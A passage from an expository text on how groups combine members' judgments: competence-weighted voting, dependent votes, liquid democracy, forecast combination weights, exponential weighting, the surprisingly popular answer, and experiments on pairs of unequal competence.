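For p = 0.9, q therefore has to be above 0.75. O'Leary, drawing on work by Howard Margolis, gives a threshold of 0.82, which matches the result of a bell-curve approximation. The exact calculation supports the lower figure for small groups. Three voters at 0.9 have a majority accuracy of 97.2 per cent, and adding two voters at 0.78 raises it to 97.7 per cent.

Newcomers below the threshold can still help, but it may take a great many of them. O'Leary considers 30 voters with competence 0.7 joined by others at 0.51, and estimates that several hundred newcomers would make up for their low competence, but the bell-curve approximation gives more than 10,000.

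### Votes that depend on one another

The log-odds weights count each vote as separate evidence, so they overstate the evidence when voters share sources or copy one another. Suppose that in the group with competences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the two weaker members rely on the same report and always vote alike. The pair then wins every disagreement with the best member, and the majority's accuracy falls from 82.6 to 70 per cent. The single-expert rule is now best, because the pair's two votes provide no more evidence than one.

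Much weaker dependence is enough to change which rule is best. If the best member's vote stays independent, the majority is more accurate than the best member only while the correlation between the two colleagues' errors is below about 0.21.

In large groups, dependence between votes can remove the benefit of numbers. Grofman and colleagues describe a result by Guillermo Owen in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability α and otherwise votes independently. Everyone, including the leader, has competence p. If p is 0.6 and α is 0.2, only 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, of the followers vote correctly when the leader is wrong. A large group is then right only when its leader is right, which happens 60 per cent of the time. For the group to be right when the leader is wrong, (1 − α)p must be above one half, so with p at 0.6, α must be below one sixth.

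Agreement is also weaker evidence in such a group. If ten people, including the leader, vote alike, their votes provide about as much evidence as seven independent votes.

Dependence can help when it makes voters wrong on different occasions. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom, chosen at random, is always wrong, while the other two are each right with probability r. If r is 0.9, each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, but the majority is right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for equally competent independent voters. When all three agree, they are all wrong, so the group does still better by choosing the opposite of any unanimous verdict.

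For more ordinary cases, Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting voters into blocs, so that votes within a bloc may depend on one another but not on votes in other blocs. The group finds the best rule for each bloc, then weights the bloc by the log-odds of its accuracy.

### Letting voters pass their votes to more competent people

A group can let its members set the weights themselves by transferring their votes. In *liquid democracy*, each member either votes directly or delegates the vote to someone else, who may pass it on. The final delegate casts all the votes received. If everyone else delegates to the most competent member, that member alone decides the outcome, as under the single-expert rule.

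Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, ask whether delegation can be guaranteed to do at least as well as direct voting. They assume, generously, that people delegate only to acquaintances more competent than themselves. Even so, delegation can make the group less accurate than a direct vote would. In one example, everyone knows a central person who is right 80 per cent of the time, and each of the others is right two thirds of the time. If they all delegate to the central person, the group is right 80 per cent of the time, whatever its size. A direct vote among just seven of the others would be right about 83 per cent of the time, and a very large direct vote would almost never be wrong.

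Kahng and colleagues' main theorem covers every *local* rule, meaning one in which people decide whether to delegate based only on whom they know and which of those people are more competent. No local rule can bring a lasting gain in some large groups while keeping its losses negligible in all of them. For a rule to bring any gain, people must sometimes delegate under it. The proof constructs a network in which many people are in exactly the situation that triggers delegation, but all know the same few experts. Nobody can tell from their own position that so many others are delegating to those experts. The experts carry enough votes to decide the outcome, and the chance that they are all wrong does not shrink as the network grows.

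A central system can avoid this by capping the number of votes any one person receives, and Kahng and colleagues prove that such a rule works under mild assumptions. As a real example of the danger, they cite *Der Spiegel*'s report on a linguistics professor in the German Pirate Party who received so many delegations that his vote was "like a decree".

Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a different model. They draw competences at random from a continuous distribution and let people delegate to anyone, so no network concentrates votes on a few experts. In one version, everyone is equally likely to delegate, and those who do choose a more competent voter at random. In another, less competent people are more likely to delegate, but delegates are chosen at random from the whole group. They prove that, with high probability,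 the largest share of votes held by one person shrinks towards zero as the group grows, and delegation raises the average competence behind the votes.

The two papers are compatible, since one looks for the worst possible network and the other describes what usually happens when delegation is fairly random. Real delegation also follows fame, as with the Pirate Party's professor. Delegation also has less room to improve the group's decision than the rise in competence suggests. If average competence is already well above 0.5, a large direct vote is almost always right, so delegation helps large groups most when it lifts an average that was below 0.5.

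Competence can also change after people have delegated. In *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) study votes in which a public report arrives between delegation and voting. Suppose the report is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. Most voters are right 70 per cent of the time in either case, while a large minority are right 98 per cent of the time if it is accurate and 48 per cent if it is misleading. The minority's average competence is higher, at 73 per cent, but if everyone else delegates to them, a large group will be wrong nearly every time the report is misleading. Gilbert and colleagues prove that delegating by average competence can do lasting harm, and that delegating to people with lower averages can help. Their most cautious rule allows delegation only to people who are more competent in both cases.

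### Experiments on delegation

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, tested whether people delegate well when they know who the experts are. They first proved that some delegation can always improve on majority voting in their model, in which the experts' competence is known and the other voters' competences range from 0.5 up to the experts' level. The best amount of delegation is small, though. In a group of five with one expert of competence 0.7, non-experts should delegate only if their own competence is below 0.543, which happens about a fifth of the time. The group is then right 73.1 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent under majority voting. If all the non-experts delegate, accuracy falls to the expert's 70 per cent.

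When one member of an odd-numbered group delegates their vote to the group's only expert, the result changes only if the two disagree and the remaining votes go against the expert by one. Delegation then sets the expert's evidence against that of two opposing votes. Mooers and colleagues therefore note in a footnote that delegation cannot improve on majority voting if every non-expert's log-odds weight is more than half the expert's. If the expert is right with probability 0.7, this condition holds when every non-expert is right with probability above about 0.604.

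In the first experiment, 300 participants voted in groups of 5 or 15 on which of two boxes held a prize. Each saw a hint and knew the probability that it was correct. They delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as the theory recommended. Other participants, who could abstain instead of delegating, abstained about as often as the theory recommended.

The differences in accuracy were too small to be statistically significant, because the rules usually produced the same decision. The researchers therefore simulated the experiment 100,000 times by resampling their data, and compared the rules on the decisions where they disagreed. Majority voting was right more often than delegation in 70 per cent of the simulated experiments with groups of five and in 67 per cent of those with groups of 15. It was right more often than abstention in only 44 per cent of those with groups of five and 31 per cent of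 those with groups of 15.

Mooers and colleagues suspected that seeing the accuracy figures might have encouraged delegation, because someone who is right 55 per cent of the time and sees an expert at 70 per cent may forget that the other members' votes count too. In the second experiment, 550 people recruited online judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, without knowing how accurate they or the experts were. The experts, who were the top fifth by recent performance, were right 63 per cent of the time in groups of five and 15, against 58 per cent for the others. People again delegated far more often than they abstained. Majority voting beat delegation in 87 per cent of the simulations for groups of five, 97 per cent for groups of 15 and 95 per cent for groups of 125.

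These results count against free delegation more than against weighting. The participants knew who the experts were and still delegated too many votes to them. The results also show that abstention can shift influence towards competent people at lower risk, since it spreads the extra influence over everyone who votes.

### The case for equal votes

A group that could measure competence perfectly might still choose to give everyone one vote. The survey *Jury theorems* contrasts democracy as a way of finding the truth with democracy as a way of representing people's views fairly. Even when the question is factual, people who have to live with the answer may see an equal vote as a mark of equal standing and feel insulted by a lower weight.

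Members may also disagree about who is competent, and whoever sets the weights can then influence the decision. Mistakes about competence can make the group much less accurate. In the group with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the majority is right 79.2 per cent of the time. Following the best member raises this by about 11 percentage points, but following one of the others by mistake lowers it by about 19. To do at least as well as the majority by following one member, the group needs to be at least 64 per cent sure that it has identified the best one.

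Unequal weights also make abuse easier. *Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2024) warns that delegation creates opportunities for bribery and control that direct voting does not. To be sure of the outcome in a group of three, a briber has to buy two votes under majority rule but only the expert's vote under the single-expert rule.

Defenders of weighted voting reply that equal votes can also harm people. In the group of five with two strong voters, majority rule is wrong 12.3 per cent of the time, compared with 7.3 per cent for log-odds weights. If the five are doctors, the extra mistakes harm patients, who have no vote. When members share the same goal, a member with a low weight gives up influence but gets better decisions. Weights based on an open record of past answers also apply the same standard to everybody, unlike weights based on rank or education. John Stuart Mill, who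 proposed extra votes for the educated in 1861, also held that the educated should never have enough votes to overrule everyone else.

The case for weighting votes by competence is stronger in some groups than in others. Grofman and colleagues report that in large groups the best weights do not seem to improve much on majority rule, so a national electorate would gain little accuracy by giving up equal votes. A small medical panel can gain much more from weighting, and its members are more likely to share a goal and to have a record of past diagnoses that can establish who is competent.

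## Setting weights when competence has to be estimated

A record of past answers measures competence only roughly, so weights based on it will be somewhat wrong. Suppose Ruth, whose typical error is 10 seals, works with a new colleague, Jonas, whose typical error is 19. Their errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed. If the group knows that Ruth is the better counter, it can adopt her count, which has a mean squared error of 100. The plain average has a larger mean squared error of (100 + 361)/4, or about 115.

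If nobody knows who is better, the group might use the estimate of whoever had the smaller total squared error on the last five counts. This rule picks Ruth about 91 per cent of the time. When it picks Jonas, the expected squared error is 361 instead of 100, so the rule's overall expected squared error is about 124. The plain average has a lower expected squared error than this rule, though a higher one than always using Ruth's estimate.

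The group could also use the same record to weight each person's opinion in inverse proportion to their mean squared error on past counts. The table compares the two policies.

| Past counts | Chance of picking Ruth | Squared error, choosing | Squared error, weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 181 | 138 |
| 2 | 78% | 157 | 112 |
| 5 | 91% | 124 | 92 |
| 10 | 97% | 107 | 84 |

Weighting becomes more accurate than the plain average after two past counts, while choosing between Ruth and Jonas takes seven. After five, weighting is also more accurate than knowing that Ruth is better and using only her figure. A misleading record usually shifts the weights only partly towards Jonas, so Ruth's figure still counts and some of the errors still cancel.

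### Choosing or averaging

How sure does a pair have to be about who is better before choosing beats averaging? If the worse member's typical error is k times the better member's, and the errors are independent and unbiased, the chance of picking the wrong person must be below

(k² − 3)/(4(k² − 1)).

For Ruth and Jonas this is 5.8 per cent, so they need to be about 94 per cent sure. With an error ratio of 3, they would need to be 81 per cent sure. The requirement never falls below 75 per cent, however large the gap between their errors, because when one person's errors are much larger than the other's, a wrong choice has about four times the expected squared error of averaging.

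In 2009, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick analysed the choice between averaging two people's estimates and using only one. Their model, as Bednarik and Schultze describe it, has three parameters: the difference in ability between the two people, the probability of detecting it, and the amount of information their judgments share. Averaging usually does better unless the difference is large and easy to detect. In four experiments, people made an estimate and then received someone else's. They chose one of the two outright in close to 50 per cent of cases, averaged them in about 20 per cent, and used some other weighting in the rest. In most comparisons, people who often averaged were more accurate than people who often chose one estimate.

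Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, give more detail on one of these studies. People kept their own estimate 36.1 per cent of the time, adopted the adviser's 10 per cent and moved roughly halfway 17.5 per cent. When they chose one estimate over the other, they therefore usually chose their own.

### How far weights may stray from the best ones

A weighted average can beat the plain average even if its weights aren't exactly optimal. In *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments*, Klein and Sprenger prove two results about how wrong the weights can be when errors are independent and unbiased.

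Unequal weights beat the plain average if, for every pair of members, the ratio of the more competent member's weight to the other's is at least one and no greater than it would be under the best weights. Ruth's best weight is four times Omar's or Lena's. So if Omar and Lena get equal weights, the group will gain from giving Ruth any weight above theirs, up to four times as much.

The other result holds even if the group ranks its members wrongly. It requires only that each member's weight lie between an equal share and that member's best weight. Take three members with variances of 100, 125 and 500, whose best weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Weights of 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25 meet the condition, although the second member gets more weight than the first. The group's variance is then 63.5, compared with 80.6 for the plain average and 50 for the best weights.

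Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If a group starts from equal weights and moves straight towards the best ones, its variance follows a parabola with its lowest point at the best weights. The group can therefore overshoot the best weights by as much as their distance from equal weights before it does worse than the plain average. For the three biologists, overshooting by that distance gives Ruth all the weight, which is why her figure and the plain average are equally accurate.

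Bias can make a weighted average less accurate than the plain average. If Ruth alone overcounted by 30 seals on average, a weight of two thirds would give the group a bias of 20 and a mean squared error of about 467. The plain average would have a bias of 10 and a mean squared error of 200. Klein and Sprenger show that weights meeting either of their conditions still help if they also make the group's bias smaller than the plain average's. If all members share the same bias, weighting reduces the mean squared error by as much as it would without the bias.

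When members' errors are correlated, weighting by competence still helps if the more competent members' errors vary less closely with those of the rest of the group. It can do harm if the best members make the same mistakes. Suppose two members with error variances of 100 always make identical errors, while a third makes independent errors with a variance of 200. Weights based on competence alone would be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which give a variance of 72. The plain average has a variance of about 67 because it gives more weight to the third member, the only one whose errors can offset the others'.

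Klein and Sprenger also consider members who set their own weights by comparing themselves with an imagined typical colleague. Each member knows their own variance σ², and all assume the typical colleague has variance s². Each then claims the weight they would deserve if all their colleagues were typical, and the group rescales the claims to sum to 1. For the biologists, the results depend on s as follows.

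| Assumed typical error of a colleague | Ruth's weight | Group's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 68 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 75 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 88 |

The group does better when its members think highly of their colleagues, because members who think poorly of the others each claim nearly all the weight, and rescaling then leaves the weights close to equal. The result depends on everyone being right about their own accuracy, which is a strong assumption.

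### Weighting with a mistaken idea of the gap

Bednarik and Schultze examine the same problem for one person who receives advice from another and misestimates the ratio of their variances by some factor. Weighting by this mistaken ratio still beats averaging in a wide range of cases. For example, if one person's typical error is 50 per cent larger than the other's, weighting is still more accurate when the estimated ratio is 50 per cent too high or too low. When the two are almost equally competent, averaging is safer because unequal weights offer little gain.

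For a pair like Ruth and Jonas, the true ratio of variances is 3.61. When this ratio exceeds 3, weighting beats averaging whenever the estimate correctly identifies the more competent person, no matter how much it exaggerates the difference between them.

Misjudging who is more accurate increases the error much more when someone chooses one figure than when they weight both. Suppose Jonas overrates his accuracy relative to Ruth's by a factor of five, and so believes that his variance is slightly smaller than hers. If he weights the two figures accordingly, the mean squared error is about 139. If he chooses one figure, he keeps his own, and the mean squared error is 361. Choosing does better than weighting only when someone correctly identifies the more accurate person but greatly underestimates that person's lead.

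Bednarik and Schultze also test a mixed policy of averaging when the two people seem similarly accurate and choosing the better one's opinion when that person seems at least three times as accurate, measured by variance. Weighting beats this policy in most cases too, because people who overestimate the gap in accuracy switch to choosing too early. Their analysis assumes independent, unbiased errors and covers only pairs, where there is just one accuracy ratio to estimate.

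### Why larger groups often do better with equal weights

In a larger group, there are more weights to estimate and more ways to get them wrong. The cost is easy to calculate if errors are unbiased and follow the bell curve, and if the group picks the weights that would have given the smallest squared error on n past questions. With N members, the expected squared error on a new question is the smallest achievable one multiplied by

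(n − 1)/(n − N).

For ten members, the factor is 1.9 with 20 past questions and still 1.1 with 100. If the ten are equally accurate and independent, the plain average is the best possible combination, and weights fitted to 20 questions would have almost twice its mean squared error.

The formula covers weights that account for correlations and may be negative. Ruth and Jonas got better results from five past counts because they knew that their errors were independent. If they also had to estimate the correlation, their expected squared error would rise from 92 to about 104. It therefore helps to know something about how members' errors are related, even if only that two members work separately.

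Economists call the strong performance of equal weights the *forecast combination puzzle*. The name comes from James Stock and Mark Watson, who found in 2004 that simple combinations of forecasts repeatedly did better than sophisticated ones. The calculation above explains much of the puzzle, since the best weights have to be estimated and errors in those estimates make the combined forecast less accurate.

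Recent work still starts from the puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes the Bates–Granger weights as performing poorly in practice, and proposes correcting the combined forecast rather than the individual ones. For example, if the combined forecast has recently been too low and its errors tend to persist, the forecaster raises the next one. This requires fewer estimates than correcting each forecaster separately. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) compares equal weights for combining stock-return forecasts with weights chosen to minimise squared error. It gives estimation uncertainty in small samples as the main weakness of the error-minimising weights.

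*The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate the weights, using artificial data. Each training series mixes two standard forecasting models in known proportions, so the network can be trained on any number of examples before it is applied to a real series. It learned to estimate the weights well on such mixtures, but this is weaker evidence about human forecasters, whose errors may not resemble those of either model.

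Huang, Broomell and Golman's *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* presents a statistical test for whether a group's record is long enough to justify using proposed weights instead of the plain average. The test finds the most plausible set of biases, variances and correlations under which the plain average would be better, then calculates how surprising the actual record would be if that set were true. The group adopts the proposed weights only if the record would be very surprising.

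In the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, about 32 past forecasts from each of nine forecasters were enough to trust the estimated best weights for inflation. For unemployment, with eight forecasters, it took about 48 from each, which would take twelve years to collect at one forecast a quarter.

Even these figures may be optimistic. Huang and colleagues left out forecasts for the crisis years 2008 and 2009 and randomly split the rest into one set for estimating weights and another for testing them. Some of the weights were therefore based on forecasts made later than the ones they were tested on, which a real group would not have had.

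However, a test like this requires more than a better-than-even chance of improvement, so a group that waits for statistical significance can miss a considerable gain. In one of their examples, two unbiased judges have typical errors of 1 and 2, an error correlation of 0.2, and records of ten judgments each. Under the test, the group would keep the plain average, which has a mean squared error of 1.45. Weights estimated from records of that length would have a mean squared error of about 1.04 on average.

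### Averaging a few of the best

A group can avoid estimating exact weights by ranking its members, averaging the opinions of the top few equally, and ignoring the rest. This requires only a rough idea of who is most competent.

Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few people. If members are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation, averaging k of them gives 1 − 1/k of the variance reduction that averaging an unlimited number would give. Five people therefore provide 80 per cent of that reduction, whatever the correlation. Beyond that, adding less competent members may make the average less accurate.

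Mannes and colleagues tested the idea on two collections of data. One contained about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as distances, temperatures and prices, made by nearly 1,400 participants in 40 experimental data sets. The other contained about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. They ranked people by their error either on the latest question or over their whole record, which for the economists gave more weight to recent quarters. The table gives each strategy's error as a fraction of the average individual's. The figures for the top few are averages over groups of two to ten.

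| Strategy | Experiments | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Top person, latest question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Top person, whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Top few, latest question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Top few, whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Following the top-ranked person was worse than averaging everyone in all four comparisons. Averaging the top few clearly beat following the top person each time, but it clearly beat the full average only for economists ranked on their latest forecasts. The published version of the paper, *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), covers 90 data sets and finds that groups of five do well in a wide range of settings. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports a similar pattern in the economists' survey, where the ten people with the best record over five quarters beat the whole panel.

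Someone who comes first among 50 people has usually been lucky as well as competent, and so tends to do worse the next time. For example, the economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate member of a *Wall Street Journal* panel of roughly 50 in the second half of 2005. In the next half-year, his forecasts of economic growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd.

In another study, 80 students predicted an interest rate over 24 periods by choosing among the forecasts of 11 economists. Half could pick either one economist or the average of all 11, and they picked a single economist 80 per cent of the time. The other half could also average any subset, and did so 59 per cent of the time, most often with two economists. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 economists in every period.

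The students' small groups included too few economists. Always averaging the previous period's top two economists would have given a mean error of 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for averaging all 11. The top three would have given 0.47 and the top six 0.46. These differences are slight, and nobody could have known in advance that six was the best number.

### Weights from members' contributions

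Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measure each member's contribution by how much the group's accuracy would change if that member left. Ranking members by their own accuracy gives two equally accurate members the same rank, even if one of them only repeats what everybody else says.

In their study, members give probabilities for future events, and the group's forecast is the average. Forecasts are scored from 0 to 100, and always answering 0.5 earns 75. A member's *contribution* is the average difference between the group's score with that member and without. Suppose four people give an event an average probability of 0.3, a fifth gives it 0.8, and the event happens. With the fifth person, the group's forecast is 0.4 and scores 64. Without them, it is 0.3 and scores 51, so the fifth person contributes 13 points. If all five had said 0.9,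 each would have contributed zero, because removing any one of them would not change the average.

Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose average contribution is negative and weight the others in proportion to their contributions. Their first data set came from a website where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 current events. To predict each event, they used the other events to calculate weights for the 420 people who had forecast at least ten events.

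| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.3 |
| Contributors, equal weights | 86.5 |
| All 420, equal weights | 83.7 |
| All 420, weighted by own past score | 77.4 |

More than half of the gain came from choosing whom to include. Weighting people by their past scores worked less well than weighting them equally. Budescu and Chen explain that forecasters tend to do well or badly together, so individual scores are a poor guide to who improves the group's forecast. The volunteers also chose which events to forecast, so a high score could reflect a preference for easy ones.

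The weights for an early event used data from later events, so Budescu and Chen also ran a fairer test on 90 new events, updating the weights only as events resolved. Contribution weights scored 87.9 against 83.6 for equal weights, and did better on 71 of the 90 events. On the economic events, however, they scored lower than equal weights, 78.6 against 83.7.

They then applied the method to the European Central Bank's survey. For inflation, it raised the average score from 57.9 to 61.0, and the plain average of the top six contributors reached 62.6. Groups of fewer than three contributors did worse than the full panel. Positive weights cannot supply knowledge that the members do not have, and for economic growth both the panel (53.4) and the contribution weights (54.5) scored below the 57.2 that anyone could get by giving every outcome the same probability.

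Only 27 per cent of the forecasters made positive contributions on both inflation and growth, while 41 per cent did so on only one. A record on one topic may therefore be a poor guide to competence on another, even a closely related one. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, contribution weights became reliable with shorter records than the estimated best weights did, partly because contribution weights often stay close to equal.

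### Learning the weights as answers come in

All of these methods assume that future performance will resemble past performance. *Exponential weighting*, which grew out of work by the computer scientists Nick Littlestone, Manfred Warmuth, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, has a guarantee that does not depend on this assumption.

A group of N members faces T questions in turn and learns the answer after each. Every member's answer incurs a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 is perfect. Before each question, the group gives member i a weight proportional to

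e^(−ηLᵢ),

where Lᵢ is that member's total loss so far and η is a positive number fixed in advance. It then picks one member at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and adopts that member's answer. This is the smooth influence rule's formula for final weights, with a member's past loss, counted negatively, as the score and η as the steepness.

The guarantee follows from tracking W, the sum of e^(−ηLᵢ) over all members. W starts at N, since nobody has lost anything yet. If the group's expected loss on a question is g, a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding implies that W shrinks to at most e^(−ηg + η²/8) times its previous value. After T questions with a total expected loss of G, W is therefore at most N × e^(−ηG + η²T/8). But W can't be smaller than the best member's own term, e^(−ηL), where L is the best member's total loss. Combining the two bounds and taking logarithms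 gives

G ≤ L + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the group's total expected loss then exceeds the best member's by at most √(T ln N / 2). For 20 members and 1,000 questions, this bound is about 39, or 0.039 per question. For 100,000 questions it is about 387, or 0.004 per question. The "best member" is whoever has the smallest total loss at the end, and nobody knows in advance who that will be.

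In the long run, the group matches the best member's record, but it does not recover that member's view on each question. Suppose the best of 20 members loses 0.2 on every question and the others lose 0.3. The best member's weight starts at 5 per cent and rises to 20 per cent after 100 questions, 54 per cent after 200 and 85 per cent after 300, but never reaches 100 per cent. Over the 1,000 questions, the group loses about 19 more than the best member, mostly at the beginning, when it often follows someone else.

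If several members have almost equally good records, the weights may stay divided among them for the whole period. The group will then often adopt an answer that the best member rejects, but this lowers its accuracy only slightly, because those answers come from members whose records are nearly as good.

Averaging can give a better guarantee than picking one member. If the members estimate quantities between 0 and 1 and the loss is the squared error, a group that adopts the weighted average with η = 1/2 has a total loss at most 2 ln N above the best member's, however many questions there are. For 20 members, that bound is about 6. The group may even have a lower total loss than its best member.

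The guarantee holds for any sequence of questions and answers, even if members' errors are biased or correlated. But the comparison is only with the single member who does best overall. If one person is best on the first 500 questions and another on the last 500, the group may do much worse than someone who followed the first person and then switched to the second. And a committee that faces a question only once has no past results to use in setting the weights.

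### Finding an informed minority without a record

A group with no track record can still ask its members what they expect others to say. McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, studies how to combine answers to a single question without outside information about competence. *A solution to the single question crowd wisdom problem*, which he published with Dražen Prelec and Sebastian Seung in *Nature* in 2017, proposes that the group choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that is more popular than its members predicted.

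The usual example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65 per cent of people say yes, since Philadelphia is a large and famous city, while 35 per cent say no because they know the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who know the answer expect many others to get it wrong. If people predict on average that 75 per cent will say yes, "no" is more popular than predicted, so the method's answer is "no".

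To see why this can work, suppose that 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65 per cent would if it were not, and that everyone knows these figures but not which case is real. Each person then predicts a share between 65 and 90 per cent, depending on how likely they think each case is, so the average prediction also lies between the two. The actual share saying yes is therefore below the average prediction if the true answer is no (65 per cent) and above it if the true answer is yes (90 per cent). This reasoning requires only that an answer be more common when it is true than when it is false, even if only a minority give it when it is true.

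Under these assumptions, a majority vote fails whenever most people would give the wrong answer. Weighting votes by confidence can fail too, because people who have never heard of Harrisburg may be just as sure as those who have.

The method depends on the informed minority knowing that it is a minority. Suppose the 35 per cent who know the answer assume it is common knowledge and predict that only 10 per cent will say yes, while the others predict 80 per cent. The average prediction is then 55.5 per cent. In fact 65 per cent say yes, which is more than predicted, so the method picks yes, the wrong answer.

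The method can also favour a wrong minority. If 10 per cent of people believe a false rumour and the group's average prediction is that 5 per cent will believe it, the rumour is surprisingly popular. People who believe a conspiracy theory often think they know something others don't, just as experts do, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

The method is less reliable in small groups, because the share of votes depends heavily on who is in the group. With five voters and a true share of 65 per cent, the observed share has a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, roughly twice the gap between 65 and the predicted 75. It takes about 90 voters for that gap to equal two standard deviations. The method therefore suits large surveys better than committees, where one informed person who disagrees with four others will often look much the same as one who is mistaken.

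## How people weigh partners of unequal competence

Most groups talk a question over, notice how sure everyone sounds and settle on an answer, without calculating weights from members' past accuracy. Psychologists have measured how well this works in pairs. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed two people a ring of six striped patches twice in quick succession, for 85 milliseconds each time. In one of the two displays, one patch had slightly more contrast than the others. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained this patch. When they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer, and in most of the experiments they then learned which answer was correct.

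Competence in this task is *sensitivity*. The researchers varied the extra contrast and plotted how often a person chose the second display against the difference in contrast between the two. The less noisy a person's perception, the more abruptly their answers switch from "first" to "second" as the difference passes zero. Sensitivity, s, is the slope of this curve at its steepest point. It is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the typical error in what the person perceives, so s² is proportional to the person's precision. A pair's joint answers are plotted the same way, and the pair beat its better member if its curve has a steeper slope than that member's.

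### What a pair might share

Bahrami and colleagues compared four accounts of what partners tell each other. The table gives the pair's sensitivity under each account, with two examples in which the stronger member's sensitivity is 1.

| What the pair does | Pair's sensitivity | Weaker member at 0.7 | Weaker member at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin when members disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
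| Follows the better member | max(s₁, s₂) | 1 | 1 |
| Shares confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| Shares signals | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.22 | 1.04 |

Members of a pair that settles disagreements by tossing a coin share only their choices. If the members choose the second display with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the pair chooses it with probability p₁p₂ + ½p₁(1 − p₂) + ½p₂(1 − p₁), which simplifies to (p₁ + p₂)/2. The pair's slope is therefore the mean of its members' slopes. A pair that has learned from feedback which member is better, and always follows that member, recovers the better member's choices.

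Suppose each member perceives a contrast difference x, chooses according to its sign, and shares a confidence of x/σ, where σ is the size of that member's own noise. The pair adds the two confidence values and chooses by the sign of the sum, which always matches the choice of the more confident member. The sum rises with the true difference at a rate of 1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂. Each member's noise adds 1 to the sum's variance, so the sum's standard deviation is √2. Dividing the rate by this standard deviation gives the formula in the table.

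Partners who share signals convey the perception x and its noise σ separately, so the pair can weight each perception by its precision. The pair's precision is then the sum of the partners' precisions, as in the best weighted average of independent estimates. In a 2001 study by Sorkin and colleagues, groups did better than their best members but were less accurate than this weighting would allow.

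Sharing confidence beats the better member, whose sensitivity is s₁, only if (s₁ + s₂)/√2 is greater than s₁, which means

s₂/s₁ > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

Below this limit, a pair does worse than its better member even if both partners report their confidence honestly and accurately. Confidence is a single number, so a partner who hears it can't tell a large difference seen through heavy noise from a small one seen clearly. Adding confidences weights each perception in proportion to 1/σ, but the most accurate weight is proportional to 1/σ².

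If Ruth and Omar combined their seal counts with these weights, Ruth's count would have twice the weight of Omar's, instead of the best weighting of four times. The result would have a variance of about 89, compared with 80 for the best weights, 100 for Ruth alone and 125 for the plain average. Sharing confidence is more accurate than the better member alone until the weaker member's typical error is 2.41 times as large as the better member's. The limit for plain averaging is 1.73 times.

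### Four experiments with pairs

| Experiment | Pairs | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Same displays, discussion, feedback | Pairs beat their better member |
| 2 | 11 | As in 1, with hidden noise for one partner, both or neither | Pairs beat their better member only when both or neither had noise |
| 3 | 14 | No discussion; one partner, picked at random, settled each disagreement | No gain over the better member |
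| 4 | 11 | Discussion but no feedback | Pairs beat their better member |

In the first experiment, the weaker member of each pair was always more than half as sensitive as the stronger one. For such pairs, models in which partners share their confidence predict almost the same gains as models in which they share their signals, and both fitted the results. Neither tossing a coin nor following the better member can explain the results, because neither lets a pair perform better than its better member.

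The researchers used the second experiment to distinguish between the two accounts of what partners share. If partners shared signals, even a pair with one very noisy member should do slightly better than its stronger member alone. Unequal pairs made no reliable gain, and in most cases where the weaker member had less than 0.4 of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair did worse than the stronger member alone. In a straight-line fit to all the results, the pair's sensitivity divided by the stronger member's was 0.74 plus 0.6 times the ratio of the weaker member's sensitivity to the stronger one's. The shared-confidence formula gives 0.71 plus 0.71 times that ratio. On the fitted line, the pair equals its stronger member at a ratio of about 0.43, close to the predicted limit.

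Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that partners may have shared their signals but used them badly. The noise also switched between partners from trial to trial without their knowledge, so no pair could learn whose view to discount. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people defer to a partner they know to be better.

The lack of gain in the third experiment is unsurprising, since two bare votes can never be more accurate than the better voter. It suggests that the gains in the first experiment came from what the partners told each other, because feedback without discussion did not produce them. The fourth result is more surprising, because those pairs gained without ever learning who had been right. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) describes a further study in which pairs without feedback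 gained nothing at first but caught up after practice.

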